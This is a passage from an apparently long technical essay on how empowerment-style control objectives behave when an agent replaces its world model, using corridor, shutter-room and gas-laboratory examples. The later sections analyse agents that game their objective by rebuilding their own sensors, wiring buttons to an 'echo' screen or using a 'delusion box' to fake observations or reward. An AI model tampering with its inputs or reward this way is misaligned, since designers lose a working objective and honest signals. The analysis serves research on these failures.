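Now suppose the agent values only control, measured by the sensor version of empowerment over two moves. It can choose left-left, left-right, right-left or right-right. From old cell 2, these sequences end in cells 1, 2, 2 and 4. The sensor reports the left end, the middle, the middle and the right end, so the agent can produce three different readings and its score is log2 3, or 1.585 bits. From old cell 1, the same sequences end in cells 1, 2, 1 and 3, which produce only two different readings, so its score is 1 bit.

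| Starting cell | Four-cell corridor: where it can end up | Sensor score | Five-cell corridor: where it can end up | Sensor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 1.585 | 1, 2, 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 1.585 | 1, 3, 5 | 1.585 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 2, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 5 | no such cell | – | 3, 4, 5 | 1 |

In the old model, the agent preferred cells 2 and 3 because it could reach either end from them in two moves. In the longer corridor, only the middle cell has that advantage. An agent that recomputes its score will therefore head for the middle cell. (It has no command for standing still, so it will step off the cell and back again.)

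The carried scores are different. New cells 2 and 4 inherit 1.585 bits from old cells 2 and 3, and the middle cell gets the average of the two, which is also 1.585. An agent that maximised this score could pace between cells 2 and 3 for ever. But the right end is three moves away from cell 2, so the agent can't bring about all three readings from there.

The fixed-partition and recomputed scores are the same in the sensor version, because the sensor divides the corridor into left end, middle and right end in both models. To distinguish them, we need the world-state version, which counts every cell the agent can reach. Each row of the table above lists three cells, so the recomputed score is 1.585 bits everywhere. The old scores were all 1.585 bits too, so the carried score is also the same everywhere, and neither score gives the agent a reason to prefer any cell.

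The fixed-partition score translates each outcome back into the old cells before counting it. From new cell 1, the agent can reach new cells 1, 2 and 3. New cells 1 and 2 translate to old cells 1 and 2, but new cell 3 translates to old cell 2 about half the time and old cell 3 the other half. This is mathematically the same as the lamp device with the faulty dimmer, so the score is also about 1.17 bits.

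From new cell 2, the agent can reach cells 1, 2 and 4, which become three different old cells, so cell 2 scores 1.585 bits. The middle cell also scores 1.585 bits, because from there the agent can reach both ends and the middle cell itself, and neither end shares an old cell with the middle. By symmetry, cells 4 and 5 have the same scores as cells 2 and 1, respectively.

| Score in the five-cell corridor | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
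|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor version, carried | 1 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1 |
| Sensor version, fixed partition | 1 | 1 | 1.585 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensor version, recomputed | 1 | 1 | 1.585 | 1 | 1 |
| World-state version, carried | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| World-state version, fixed partition | 1.17 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.17 |
| World-state version, recomputed | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 |

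Under the world-state version, the agent was indifferent between cells in the old model, and it can reach three cells from anywhere in the new one. The fixed-partition score nevertheless makes it avoid the ends, solely because the mapping of the middle cell is uncertain.

This kind of artefact can't arise with the latches, where each new state lies inside one old state and the old model predicted the shutter correctly. In such cases the fixed-partition score equals the carried score, because the agent can reach the same old states with the same probabilities as the old model predicted. The two scores differ only if the old model made false predictions or the map is uncertain, and both are true in the corridor. The fixed-partition score also can't exceed the recomputed world-state score, because translating an outcome into the old states never adds information about the agent's actions (the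 data-processing inequality).

### Which score is still about control?

The carried score keeps the agent's preferences as close to the old ones as the map allows, so it is the easiest to defend to someone who has watched the agent behave well and wants no surprises. But it is a poor reading of "maximise control". The robot with the unplugged lamp would keep going to the lamp room, though nothing it does there affects the lamp. Once the agent stops updating its scores, it is maximising an ordinary utility function that used to coincide with control.

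The fixed-partition score measures control, and it responds correctly to the unplugged lamp. It also avoids some of the strange results of refining a model. For example, it leaves out the memory chip that logs every press, because the old model did, so the robot keeps the preferences that recomputing would erase.

The old model may have left out things worth including. If the robot learns to work the latches, most people would say it has gained an ability, but its fixed-partition score doesn't go up. The score also depends on the agent's history, so two robots with identical bodies and world models could prefer different rooms just because one of them once had a cruder model.

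The recomputed score avoids this dependence on history and needs no translation map. It is also the most literal reading of the objective. If the old model was only the agent's best guess about which outcomes exist, a better model should replace it, just as someone who wants to see every species of bird in a country should use an up-to-date list. That analogy assumes the new list is more correct, not merely longer. Biologists can help judge a list of birds, though even they disagree about where one species ends and another begins. It is much less clear what would make a list of outcomes correct for latches and memory chips.

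In *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, Gillis mentions "maximizing degrees of freedom" as a value that minds might drift towards after ontological crises. A mind that did would still have to decide what counts as a degree of freedom each time its model changed.

### What a further goal would settle

A porter who has to answer a bell at either end of the corridor within two moves can easily choose between the readings. The porter needs to wait in the middle cell, where the recomputed sensor score is highest. The carried score would allow waiting in cell 2, which is too far from the right end to answer a bell there in time. In the shutter room, the latches matter to a locksmith but not to someone who wants daylight.

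The agent may first need to translate the further goal. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes this as part of the *pointers problem*, which is that people's goals are about variables in their own world models rather than the microscopic state of the universe. But once the agent has translated its goal, it doesn't need a separate theory of which distinctions count towards control.

A pure control-maximiser has no such goal to consult. It could choose the reading that would give it the most control in future, but it would first need a way to measure control. Whether it uses the recomputed score or the fixed-partition score, an agent that maximises that same score will come out best, assuming it plans well. The comparison therefore favours whichever reading supplied the score.

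The agent might try to decide how to score control before it switches models, while it has only one division into states. A successor that keeps the old distinctions and corrects its predictions would score best by those distinctions, so the agent would have some reason to commit to the fixed-partition score. A far-sighted agent may well do this, but that doesn't show that the old distinctions were the right ones, because an agent with any objective, even a silly one, has reason to prefer successors that share it.

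A designer is in a better position, because they presumably built the agent for some purpose and can choose the reading that serves it. De Blanc similarly imagines, for ordinary goals, a programmer who specifies a utility function on a model they understand. Before anyone turns the agent on, a program translates that function to all the other models the agent might adopt. For a control objective, the programmer would also have to specify the reading.

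### Objections to the method

De Blanc acknowledges that his method isn't computationally practical for large models. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter argues that choosing an ontology and upgrading it involve so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms is "doomed or at least highly premature". The corridor example gives this some support. The algorithm handles the goal of standing at the right end, but no translation map can determine whether an agent should count the old distinctions or the new ones.

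Another commenter in the thread finds the Kullback–Leibler divergence unmotivated and points out that it isn't symmetric: D(P ‖ Q) and D(Q ‖ P) usually differ. The asymmetry matters less than it seems because the full criterion includes terms in both directions, so swapping the old and new models leaves the total unchanged. But the choice of divergence still needs to be justified. Minimising it favours maps that preserve predictions, but the best pair de Blanc found still blurs the middle cell enough to change the fixed-partition scores.

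The agent may also not need to search for the map, because the evidence that led it to change its model will often show how the two models correspond. Suppose the agent learned about the fifth cell by finding an extra space just before the right end. It would then sensibly match new cells 3 and 4 with old cell 3. Under this map, the fixed-partition score is 1 bit for the right end and 1.585 bits for every other cell, so the agent now avoids only the right end. The corridor is the same in both cases, so the change in behaviour comes from how the agent discovered the fifth cell.

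Translated values can also be too coarse. Suppose a ten-cell corridor turns out to have a hundred cells, ten inside each old one, and the agent's goal is to be as far to the right as possible. If every new cell takes the utility of the old cell that contains it, utility rises only at the old cell boundaries, and the agent has no reason to keep moving once it enters the last old cell. One remedy is to choose a smooth utility function whose average over each old cell matches the old value. Many functions meet this condition, so someone has to specify which kinds are better. A probabilistic map can also smooth the jumps by letting cells near a boundary take part of their value from each side.

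Control scores carried over from the old model have the same steps, but a control-maximiser can fill in the detail by applying its formula to the new cells, without anyone supplying extra preferences. This is a reason to recompute the scores, provided the new cells are worth distinguishing.

### Valuing only in the original model's terms

A simpler proposal from forum discussions of the paper is to let the agent build any model it likes but require it to assign value using only its original model's concepts. People arguably do something like this. Someone who learns that a table is mostly empty space still thinks of it as a table, and uses physics only when a question requires it.

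For a control-maximiser, the proposal amounts to using the fixed-partition score permanently. It also works for POWER and attainment. The reward functions that POWER averages over are ordinary utility functions on the old states, so the agent can translate each one with φ and take the average. In the shutter room, each latch state gets its old state's reward, so discovering the latches leaves POWER unchanged. With a deterministic map, a goal defined as a set of old states becomes the set of new states inside those old states. If the map is probabilistic, a new state may satisfy a goal only with some probability, and someone has to decide whether that is enough.

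The proposal still needs a translation map, because the agent has to recognise the old concepts in its new model. The choice of original model also becomes very important. An agent that learns from experience may begin with a model that barely distinguishes light from dark, and if it froze its distinctions then, it would never count more than two outcomes. Freezing them later avoids this, but somebody has to choose when. For an agent with a goal, the natural moment is when its concepts are good enough to express what its designers want, but a pure control-maximiser has no equivalent moment.

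### Concepts that any good model must contain

The map would be less arbitrary if some of the old distinctions had to reappear in every adequate new model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind about latents that explain what two observations have in common. A *latent* is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations.

Suppose there are two slightly noisy light meters on opposite sides of the living room. The lamp's setting is a *natural latent* over the two readings if it meets two conditions:

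- **Mediation:** for someone who knows the lamp's setting, one reading reveals nothing further about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either reading alone is enough to work out the lamp's setting.

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latents. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation and Alice's is natural, then hers is a function of his, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out hers. This is because Alice's latent can be read off either observation, which makes it part of what the two observations share, and everything they share has to pass through Bob's latent.

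The converse is also true. If Alice's latent satisfies mediation but not redundancy, Bob could use a latent from which hers can't be recovered. He could use either the first observation or the second as his latent, since each trivially explains everything the two share. Alice's latent can be recovered from each observation alone only if it satisfies redundancy.

Real cases usually meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. In the worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches usually agree, except when the coin is close to fair. On average, knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's result. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

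If Alice's model is the agent's old one and Bob's is its replacement, the theorem shows which old distinctions are certain to have a translation. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use it to check whether their concepts are likely to survive in future theories. Unlike hill-climbing, the theorem guarantees that these translations exist in every new model that meets its assumptions, including models nobody has thought of yet, but the agent still has to find them.

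### Would the distinctions that matter for control qualify?

Some of them would. Put two cameras in the shutter room, one on each side, and let both take a picture after the robot's last press. Each camera can see the shutter, and the memory chip is visible only to the left one. The shutter's position is then a natural latent over the two pictures. The full log of presses isn't, because the right camera can't reveal it. A robot that counted only natural latents would have 1 bit of control in this room, and 2 bits in the lamp room if the cameras there were set up in the same way. It would go to the lamp room, although a complete log of its presses had made the recomputed scores equal. (This application to control is new, and so are the ones that follow.)

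For such a robot, the carried, fixed-partition and recomputed scores would also all agree, as long as both models predict the same pictures for every sequence of presses. Each picture alone determines the natural latent, so control over the latent depends only on how the presses affect the pictures. The latent may have a different name in the new model, but this doesn't change the capacity.

A drawback of counting natural latents is that it ignores any difference visible in only one place. For example, a robot that could write a novel on a single sheet of paper would get no credit for it until somebody made a copy. Control over something that either camera alone can reveal is never greater than control over what one camera sees, so counting natural latents is a stricter form of the sensor version of empowerment.

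The result also depends on what the robot compares. If someone installs a copy of the memory chip on the right side of the room, the full log becomes a natural latent, every room scores 4 bits again, and the robot loses its preference. Comparing a picture taken before the presses with one taken after them is even worse, because the information they share tends to be about things the robot didn't change, such as the colour of the walls. Wentworth and Lorell give a more general example, in which the natural latent between an early state and a late one is the part that stays the same. They assume that the two agents can agree on how to split the world into separate observations. For a control-maximiser, that choice determines much of what the choice of partition determined before.

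The theorem's other main assumption is that the two models make the same predictions about the observations, so it doesn't apply to the corridor. After three moves to the right from the left end, the old model predicts the reading "right end" and the new one predicts "middle". Many changes of model violate this assumption, since false predictions are a common reason for replacing a model.

Fairly close predictions are not enough either. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost sure that the output copies the input, and the other is almost sure that the output and input are unrelated. Their predictions are close in the sense that about 50 bits of evidence would bring either agent round to the other's view. Yet the whole message is approximately a natural latent for the first agent, while a latent containing no information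 is enough for the second.

If an agent chose the channel's input, it would have about a million bits of control over the output under the first model and almost none under the second. The jump therefore reflects a real difference in control, and a measure that smoothed it over would be misleading. But the jump also means that an agent can't assume its old natural latents will survive just because its new model makes similar predictions.

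A commenter on that post suggests counting two models as similar if they lead to similar policies for acting in the world. An agent with a goal could use this test. But a control-maximiser's preferred policies depend on which distinctions it counts, so it would have to choose a division into states before it could run the test.

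## Working through a change to a finer physical theory

The first ontological crisis that de Blanc describes is a change of physics. An agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal is easy to specify. In a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not mention them at all. De Blanc asks how the agent could then define its utility function, but does not take the example further.

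Now suppose the agent wants control over a gas instead. A robot works in a sealed laboratory with three gas cylinders, each with a panel of two buttons, and it can make ten presses at one panel. The first panel works a heater and a piston, and can leave the gas in any of eight combinations of pressure and temperature. The second works only a piston, which gives two combinations. The third isn't connected to anything. If the robot's model describes a gas only by its pressure and temperature, its world-state empowerment at the three panels is 3 bits, 1 bit and 0 bits. (This example and its figures are new.)

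The robot then adopts a model that contains the position and velocity of every molecule in the laboratory. It can usually translate the new states into the old ones, because the temperature of a gas depends on the average energy of its molecules' motion. The translation sometimes fails, since a gas with a shock wave passing through it has no single temperature. Even so, the robot will still prefer the first cylinder if it uses the fixed-partition score, but the recomputed score causes more problems.

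### Why every outcome can become different

The laws of a closed system are reversible in both classical and quantum mechanics, which means that two different states never turn into the same state. If two sequences of presses first differ at the fourth press, the laboratory is in the same *microstate* (its complete physical state, down to each molecule) just before that press. Pressing left instead of right moves the robot's finger, the button and the nearby air differently, so the microstates now differ. If the remaining presses are the same, the microstates stay different forever. This is true even at the disconnected panel, because pressing its buttons slightly warms their springs.

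If the later presses differ too, they could cancel out the earlier difference. On an empty grid, stepping east then west ends in the same cell as stepping west then east, although each step is reversible. A real robot would warm different patches of floor on the two routes. The argument therefore also requires that the outcome include the full microstate, with the floor, the buttons and the air as well as the gas, and that no press can overwrite the traces of earlier ones. Someone who knew the final microstate could then identify the last press, work out the state before it, and continue back to the first. The 1,024 possible sequences lead to 1,024 different outcomes, so all three panels reach the ceiling of 10 bits.

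Overwriting is possible because empowerment treats each press as an intervention from outside the system. The intervention sets a switch to "left" regardless of its previous position. This erases the switch's record of earlier presses, although the laws of motion never erase information. A trace of those presses survives only if the switch had already affected something else.

The traces also have to be distinguishable from the disorder around them. Suppose the gas starts in one of a million equally likely microstates, and each button only shuffles the gas among those million. From any particular microstate, left and right lead to different results. But after either press, all million are still equally likely, so we can't infer from the final microstate which button the robot pressed unless we know the initial one. If the robot knows only the pressure and temperature, it has 0 bits of control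 over this gas. Levers and memory chips start in a known condition, so they could still record every press.

In quantum mechanics, two states can be different but too similar for any measurement to tell them apart reliably. The laws of a closed system preserve this similarity. Two actions that disturb the world in almost the same way will therefore always be hard to distinguish, while pressing two separate buttons produces states that are easy to distinguish and remain so. Quantum mechanics also gives a gas with limited energy and volume a finite but enormous number of distinguishable states. A litre of air at room temperature has an entropy of roughly 10^24 bits, far more than is needed to record ten presses.

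When these conditions hold, a robot that recomputes its score has no reason to prefer one cylinder over another. It would avoid only situations in which it could make fewer distinguishable choices, such as being switched off. Under reversible laws, Hoel's effective information would not restore its preferences either.

A similar problem occurs in simulations. Salge and colleagues call empowerment "meaningless" when it reaches this ceiling in a noiseless simulation. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, say that this usually happens in noiseless simulations of continuous control tasks. They add a small random error, which they interpret as the limited precision of either the agent's actions or its sensors.

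### What a gauge can tell apart

If the robot measures control over its sensor readings, the cylinders' scores differ again. With a thermometer and a pressure gauge that can distinguish the eight combinations, the scores are again 3 bits, 1 bit and 0 bits, however many molecules the model contains.

Pressure and temperature actually vary continuously, so the robot's control depends on how precisely it can read them. If the errors follow a bell curve (Gaussian noise) and the strength of the robot's actions is limited, its capacity is

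C = ½ log2(1 + signal/noise)

Here the signal is the largest variance that the robot's actions can give the pressure, and the noise is the variance of the gauge's errors. If the signal is three times the noise, capacity is ½ log2 4, or 1 bit. If a new gauge makes errors a tenth as large, their variance falls a hundredfold. The signal-to-noise ratio then rises from 3 to 300, and capacity rises to ½ log2 301, or about 4.1 bits. Reducing the errors to a tenth again would raise capacity to about 7.4 bits, and capacity grows without limit as the errors approach zero.

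If someone has fitted a better gauge, the higher score reflects a real gain in what the robot can detect. But in the world-state version, the noise may just be a number the modeller chose.

The choice of noise level can also change which situation the agent prefers. Suppose the robot can control only temperature at one cylinder, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15. At another, it can control pressure and temperature separately, each with a ratio of 1. Reducing the noise variance a hundredfold reverses the order:

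| | One quantity, ratio 15 | Two quantities, ratio 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Original noise | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Noise variance cut a hundredfold | 5.3 bits | 6.7 bits |

At high precision, each tenfold improvement in precision adds about 3.3 bits for every quantity the robot can control independently. So as precision increases, the number of these quantities eventually matters more than how far the robot can vary each one.

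Salge and colleagues report a similar reversal in a simulated pendulum with a motor. With a weak motor, empowerment is high when the pendulum is upright and low when it hangs down. With a stronger motor, a new region of high empowerment appears around the hanging position, and the pendulum stays there. A strong motor can move the pendulum from the bottom to all the relevant positions without swinging it back and forth to build momentum. In their approximation, empowerment depends only on the ratio of motor power to noise, so assuming a more precise sensor would change it in the same way as fitting a stronger motor.

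A "sensor" in these models needn't be a physical device. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) use a matrix to select which parts of its future state an agent tries to control, and add noise to keep capacity finite. In their simulation, a flock of 125 agents, each maximising its own empowerment, splits into two bands heading in opposite directions. In an earlier model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach moved together in the same direction. Shah and colleagues say that the exact choice of sensors matters, but the two models also differ in their objectives and available actions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors.

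### A force towards open futures

Empowerment comes from information theory, but physicists have proposed a similar drive in the form of a force. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, begin with *entropic forces*, which push a system towards conditions that it can realise in more ways. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its molecules have many more tangled arrangements than straight ones. Wissner-Gross and Freer apply the same idea to possible futures instead of present arrangements:

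Force at X₀ = T_c × the gradient of S_c(X, τ) at X₀

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B × sum over paths from X of P(path) × ln P(path)

X is a possible present state of the system, X₀ is its actual present state, and τ is how far into the future the paths extend. P(path) is the probability that the system follows a given path from X, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, and T_c sets the strength of the force. For continuous paths, the sum becomes an integral. The system moves towards states from which its future is more varied.

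In one simulation, the force pushes a particle towards the centre of a box. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that the centre is farthest from the walls, so it gives the particle the greatest variety of paths. In another, the force acts on a cart with a pole hanging from it. The cart swings the pole up and balances it, apparently because an upright pole can reach other angles with less effort. This works only if the force is strong enough compared with the energy needed to lift the pole, and if τ is longer than the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle. In two further simulations, discs knock an object out of a tube and pull a string together. Wissner-Gross and Freer compare these behaviours to tool use and cooperation in animals.

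The proposal's formula measures the variety of possible futures, regardless of whether the agent or chance selects among them. If the corridor robot's latches settle at random, they add 3 bits to the entropy of its future but nothing to its control. Inside Science, a news service, nevertheless described the proposal as an impulse to seize control of future events. Salge and colleagues call the idea a simpler "proto-empowerment" and say that nobody has yet derived a principle from basic physics that would make real systems behave this way.

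The force depends on a division of the world too. In the formula, a *macrostate* is the set of all paths that begin from one present state of the system. Someone has to decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its environment, which supplies the random kicks in the simulations. Wissner-Gross and Freer note that the force vanishes if the system and environment are deterministic. If a finer model tracked every molecule that hits the particle and predicted its motion exactly, each complete starting state would have only one path. S_c would then be zero everywhere, and no force would move the particle to the centre. Empowerment stops favouring some states over others for the opposite reason: the robot's choices lead to as many different outcomes as possible.

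Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that real agents could estimate the force by sampling futures from a learned model of their world. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) still uses this approach, with agents that estimate S_c at their current position and move towards higher S_c. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) assigns equal probability to every available future path, so path entropy is the logarithm of the number of paths, and merging or splitting paths changes it directly.

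The most serious published criticism is a mathematical one from Kappen (2013), whose *Comment* considers a system that moves in discrete time steps and receives random kicks of the same size wherever it is. Each kick adds an amount of entropy to the path that doesn't depend on where the system started, so every starting state has the same path entropy and the force is zero. Kappen says that the particle and the cart with its pole both satisfy these assumptions, so the theory can't explain their behaviour. Bouncing off the walls doesn't make the path entropy depend on the starting state, because each bounce only mirrors the path that the particle would otherwise have taken.

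A small new example shows how this result depends on what a path records. Suppose a particle receives one of three equally likely kicks, which moves it one cell left, one cell right or nowhere. In the middle of the box, each kick leads to a different cell, so the entropy is 1.58 bits. Next to the left wall, a left kick makes the particle bounce back into its starting cell, so it ends in the same place as it would with no kick. If a path records only positions, the entropy there is 0.92 bits, and the force pushes the particle away from the wall. If a path also records velocity, the bounced particle differs from the stationary one, so the entropy is 1.58 bits everywhere and there is no force. Wissner-Gross and Freer include momentum as well as position, so their particle corresponds to the case with no force.

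Kappen accepts that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation simulations, but not the particle or the pole. He finds that path entropy becomes infinite in continuous time. One can instead measure the entropy relative to a reference motion, which could produce a force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one. Choosing the reference would be part of choosing the objective of an agent that follows the force.

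Other criticisms matter less here. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, mainly argues that his own earlier work contains the same relations in a simpler form. In *Stuck in the middle again*, the science writer Philip Ball (2013) reports an objection that the psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Ernest Davis made in the *New Yorker*. They said the physics was "made up", since real particles don't appear to look ahead. Ball replies that physicists often learn from asking what would happen under an invented law, though he thinks a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's start-up overstated what the method could do. An engineer could still build an agent that follows an invented law, but the law's success in a simulation wouldn't show that the division into states it relies on has a special status in nature.

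### Looking for a partition in physics itself

Shalizi and Moore argue in *What Is a Macrostate?* that macrostates are partly subjective and partly objective. We start with the quantities we can observe, which depend on us, and refine them into essentially the predictive states of Rosas and colleagues, which depend on how the system behaves. A robot that starts with a pressure gauge may discover that it also needs to track temperature. But if it starts by tracking every molecule, it already has a predictive model and no reason to merge microstates into macrostates.

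Thermodynamic *free energy* seems to offer a less subjective way to divide states. At constant temperature and volume, it is

F = U − TS

where U is the system's energy, T its temperature and S its entropy. The decrease in F is the most work that anyone can extract from a process at constant temperature. An agent could count two states as different only if their free energy differed. Different molecular arrangements of a gas with the same pressure and temperature would then count as one state, and the traces of individual presses would mostly disappear. (The application of free energy to control is new, as is the application of decoherence below.)

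But this division ignores differences that an agent can control. Two different novels printed with the same amount of ink can have the same free energy, so an agent that could write either would get no credit for being able to choose between them. The agent could instead maximise the free energy available to it, but its goal would then be to store fuel, which is more specific than control.

Free energy also depends on what one can tell apart. Suppose a box holds half a mole of gas on each side of a partition, at the same temperature and pressure, and no known instrument can tell the two gases apart. Removing the partition seems to waste no free energy. Someone then discovers a membrane that lets through only one of the gases. With that membrane, they could have extracted up to about 1,700 joules of work at room temperature as the gases mixed. The discovery raises the free energy we assign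 to the original box, although the gas in it is the same. An agent that knew the exact microstate would assign the gas zero entropy, so all its energy would count as free. A finer model can therefore change the free energy that was supposed to determine which distinctions count.

Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, point out that the "free energy" in theories of free energy minimisation is an information-theoretic quantity, not the thermodynamic one. They also note that empowerment doesn't account for energy use, and they study the ratio of predictability gained to work done. A control objective could similarly penalise the agent's energy use. This would give the robot a reason to prefer actions that use less energy, but those actions would still leave traces as a side effect.

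*Decoherence* might identify the relevant states without referring to work. In quantum mechanics, a dust grain can in principle be in a combination of two positions. Air molecules and light scatter off the grain differently depending on its position, so they quickly carry away information about where it is. The combination then behaves, for all practical purposes, like separate alternatives. The states that best survive this process are called *pointer states*, and for everyday objects they have fairly definite positions. This helps de Blanc's agent somewhat, because a quantum model can still contain approximately localised objects, even if atoms aren't fundamental to it.

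Decoherence helps rule out strange divisions for measuring control, such as one based on combinations of a shutter being up and down, but it doesn't determine how finely to divide positions. A grain's pointer states overlap, and someone still has to decide whether moving it by a thousandth of a millimetre counts as a different outcome. The result also depends on where we draw the boundary between the grain and its environment.

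Decoherence doesn't remove the log of button presses either. Each setting of a memory chip is as definite as the position of a shutter, and the environment soon contains information about both. If the robot counted every alternative that decoherence separates, the chip alone could bring all three panels back to 10 bits. An agent could ignore alternatives that few parts of the environment record, much as it could count only natural latents, but it would have to decide how many records are enough.

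## When the agent can change its own sensors, actuators and model

The gas robot regained its preferences when it measured control over its gauges instead of over molecules. This suggests that control-maximisers in general can avoid an ontological crisis by counting only the readings their sensors can show. As de Blanc points out, a new theory doesn't change the list of possible readings. But he assumes the agent's lists of possible actions and readings are fixed.

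That assumption is risky for a control-maximising agent. An agent whose goal is a dim lamp wants a better light meter only if the meter helps it keep the lamp dim. A control-maximiser's score, by contrast, depends directly on how many actions and readings it has, so it has a reason to increase both.

### Upgrading the interface

Suppose the corridor robot is in the right room, where its four presses set the shutter and three latches, but its only sensor reports whether the shutter is up or down. Its 16 sequences of presses would allow 4 bits of control, but the 1-bit sensor limits that control to 1 bit.

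An 8-bit camera, which can produce 256 different pictures, raises the limit to 4 bits. The robot reaches this limit if the camera shows the latches. If the room had no latches, the robot could produce only two different pictures, so it would still have 1 bit of control.

A better camera wouldn't help, because the robot can't produce more than 16 outcomes. It now needs new actuators, or time for more presses. A panel with four buttons instead of two would give it 256 sequences, or 8 bits, which matches the camera. To go beyond 8 bits, the robot would have to enlarge both its sensor and its set of actions. If upgrades carry no penalty, it always has a reason to keep upgrading.

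De Blanc leaves the replacement of sensors and motors to others, and his method can't handle it as it stands. It compares the probability of each reading in the old model with the probability of the same reading in the new one. The old sensor has two readings and the camera has 256, so most of the camera's readings have no counterpart in the old model. The old model also makes no predictions about a button that didn't exist. The robot therefore needs a way to translate readings as well as states. It must decide whether eight pictures of a raised shutter, each with the latches in a different position, count as one outcome or eight, which is the choice that counting readings was supposed to avoid.

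### Sensors designed to maximise empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, searched by computer for the sensors that give an agent the most empowerment. The agent lives on an endless grid with a signal source at its centre, and at each step it can move in one of four directions or stay put. Its sensor consists of up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around the agent, within a 21-by-21-cell square. The sensor's only output is which detector picks up the strongest signal.

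The search scores each layout by the agent's four-step empowerment, minus a small charge for every detector. It keeps the five best layouts, mutates them by adding and removing detectors, and repeats this for 1,000 generations. In this set-up, the sensor is the bottleneck. The agent can reach 41 cells in four steps, which would give it 5.4 bits if it could tell them all apart, but 20 detectors can show at most 4.3 bits. (These two limits are new calculations.)

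When the agent starts within 11 cells of the source, the best detectors form a blob, which roughly registers the agent's position in two dimensions. When it starts 12 or more cells away, they form an arc, which registers only the direction of the source. This is probably because no detector can be more than ten cells to either side of the agent, so a distant agent can't place detectors around the source.

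The formula, the world and the actions are the same in every run, but the best way to divide the world depends on where the agent is when it chooses its sensor. An agent that designed its sensor near the source and then walked away would still have a sensor suited to the place it had left. The best sensor layout isn't always unique. At some distant starting points, repeated searches found nearly identical layouts, but close to the source they found different layouts with equal empowerment.

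Klyubin and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, fixing the sensor and evolving the actuators, and found many different sets of moves that were equally good. They suggest that an agent can compensate for an odd set of moves by choosing its moves cleverly, whereas a sensor can only detect differences that exist in the world.

In their later survey, Salge and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that natural evolution increases an organism's empowerment. On this view, animals should lose senses that give them no information about the effects of their actions, as fish that live in permanent darkness tend to lose their eyes. They suggest testing the hypothesis by evolving simulated agents for some other purpose and checking whether their empowerment rises.

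### A keypad wired to a screen

The evolved detectors could respond only to the signal. A robot that can build any sensor can raise its score more easily by connecting its button panel directly to its sensor input, so that each reading lists the buttons it has just pressed. Its 16 sequences then produce 16 different readings, which gives it 4 bits of control.

No sensor that looks at the world can give a higher capacity than this echo, because capacity can't exceed the bits in the robot's choice of actions and the echo reaches that limit. In many places such a sensor gives less. If the latches settle at random, for example, the camera gives the robot 1 bit of control over its readings, while the echo still gives it 4, as it would even beside a disconnected panel.

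The robot can then raise the limit by adding buttons that do nothing except appear in the echo. With 256 of these buttons, each press adds 8 bits to its control score, provided the sensor has room to show the whole sequence. The score now measures how many buttons the robot has and how much its sensor can show. The robot would still have a use for resources, since a longer record needs more memory, but it would have no reason to care what happens in the rest of the building.

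Salge and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent can sense every action it has ever taken. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the gods who needed human champions to fight the Trojan War. An agent that can do and perceive everything finds every situation equally good, so they conclude that its senses and powers must be limited before empowerment can guide it. They treat this as a problem for whoever selects the sensors. If the agent selects them, it has no reason to avoid this outcome, because every situation would then have the highest possible score.

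An agent can create an echo even if it keeps its original sensor. A robot with a fixed 8-bit camera can put a screen in front of the lens and use its buttons to choose the picture. This satisfies de Blanc's assumption because the list of possible readings hasn't changed, but the readings no longer depend on the room.

### Is the robot deluding itself?

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied a similar problem for agents with other goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes their *delusion box*, which lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. An agent that maximises reward can set the box to show the maximum reward at every step. Once the agent is confident enough that the box exists, it expects more reward from using the box than from acting in the world. Ring and Orseau argue that agents that aim to reach some observation, or to predict their next one,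 would also use the box. Hibbard notes that these arguments aren't complete proofs.

A control-maximiser would use the box differently. A box stuck on one picture, however good, would leave it with 0 bits of control, because nothing it did would change the picture. It would want a box with a dial. If the agent can choose any reading at each step, its one-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of possible readings, which is the most that sensor allows. (This application of the delusion box to control is new.)

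"Delusion" may be the wrong word for this, since the robot need not believe anything false. It knows that it controls the screen. Its designer can call the echo a failure because the screen wasn't the point, but the echo satisfies the agent's objective. An agent that values control for its own sake has no further reason to prefer controlling a shutter to controlling a screen.

### Defining control on the learned model

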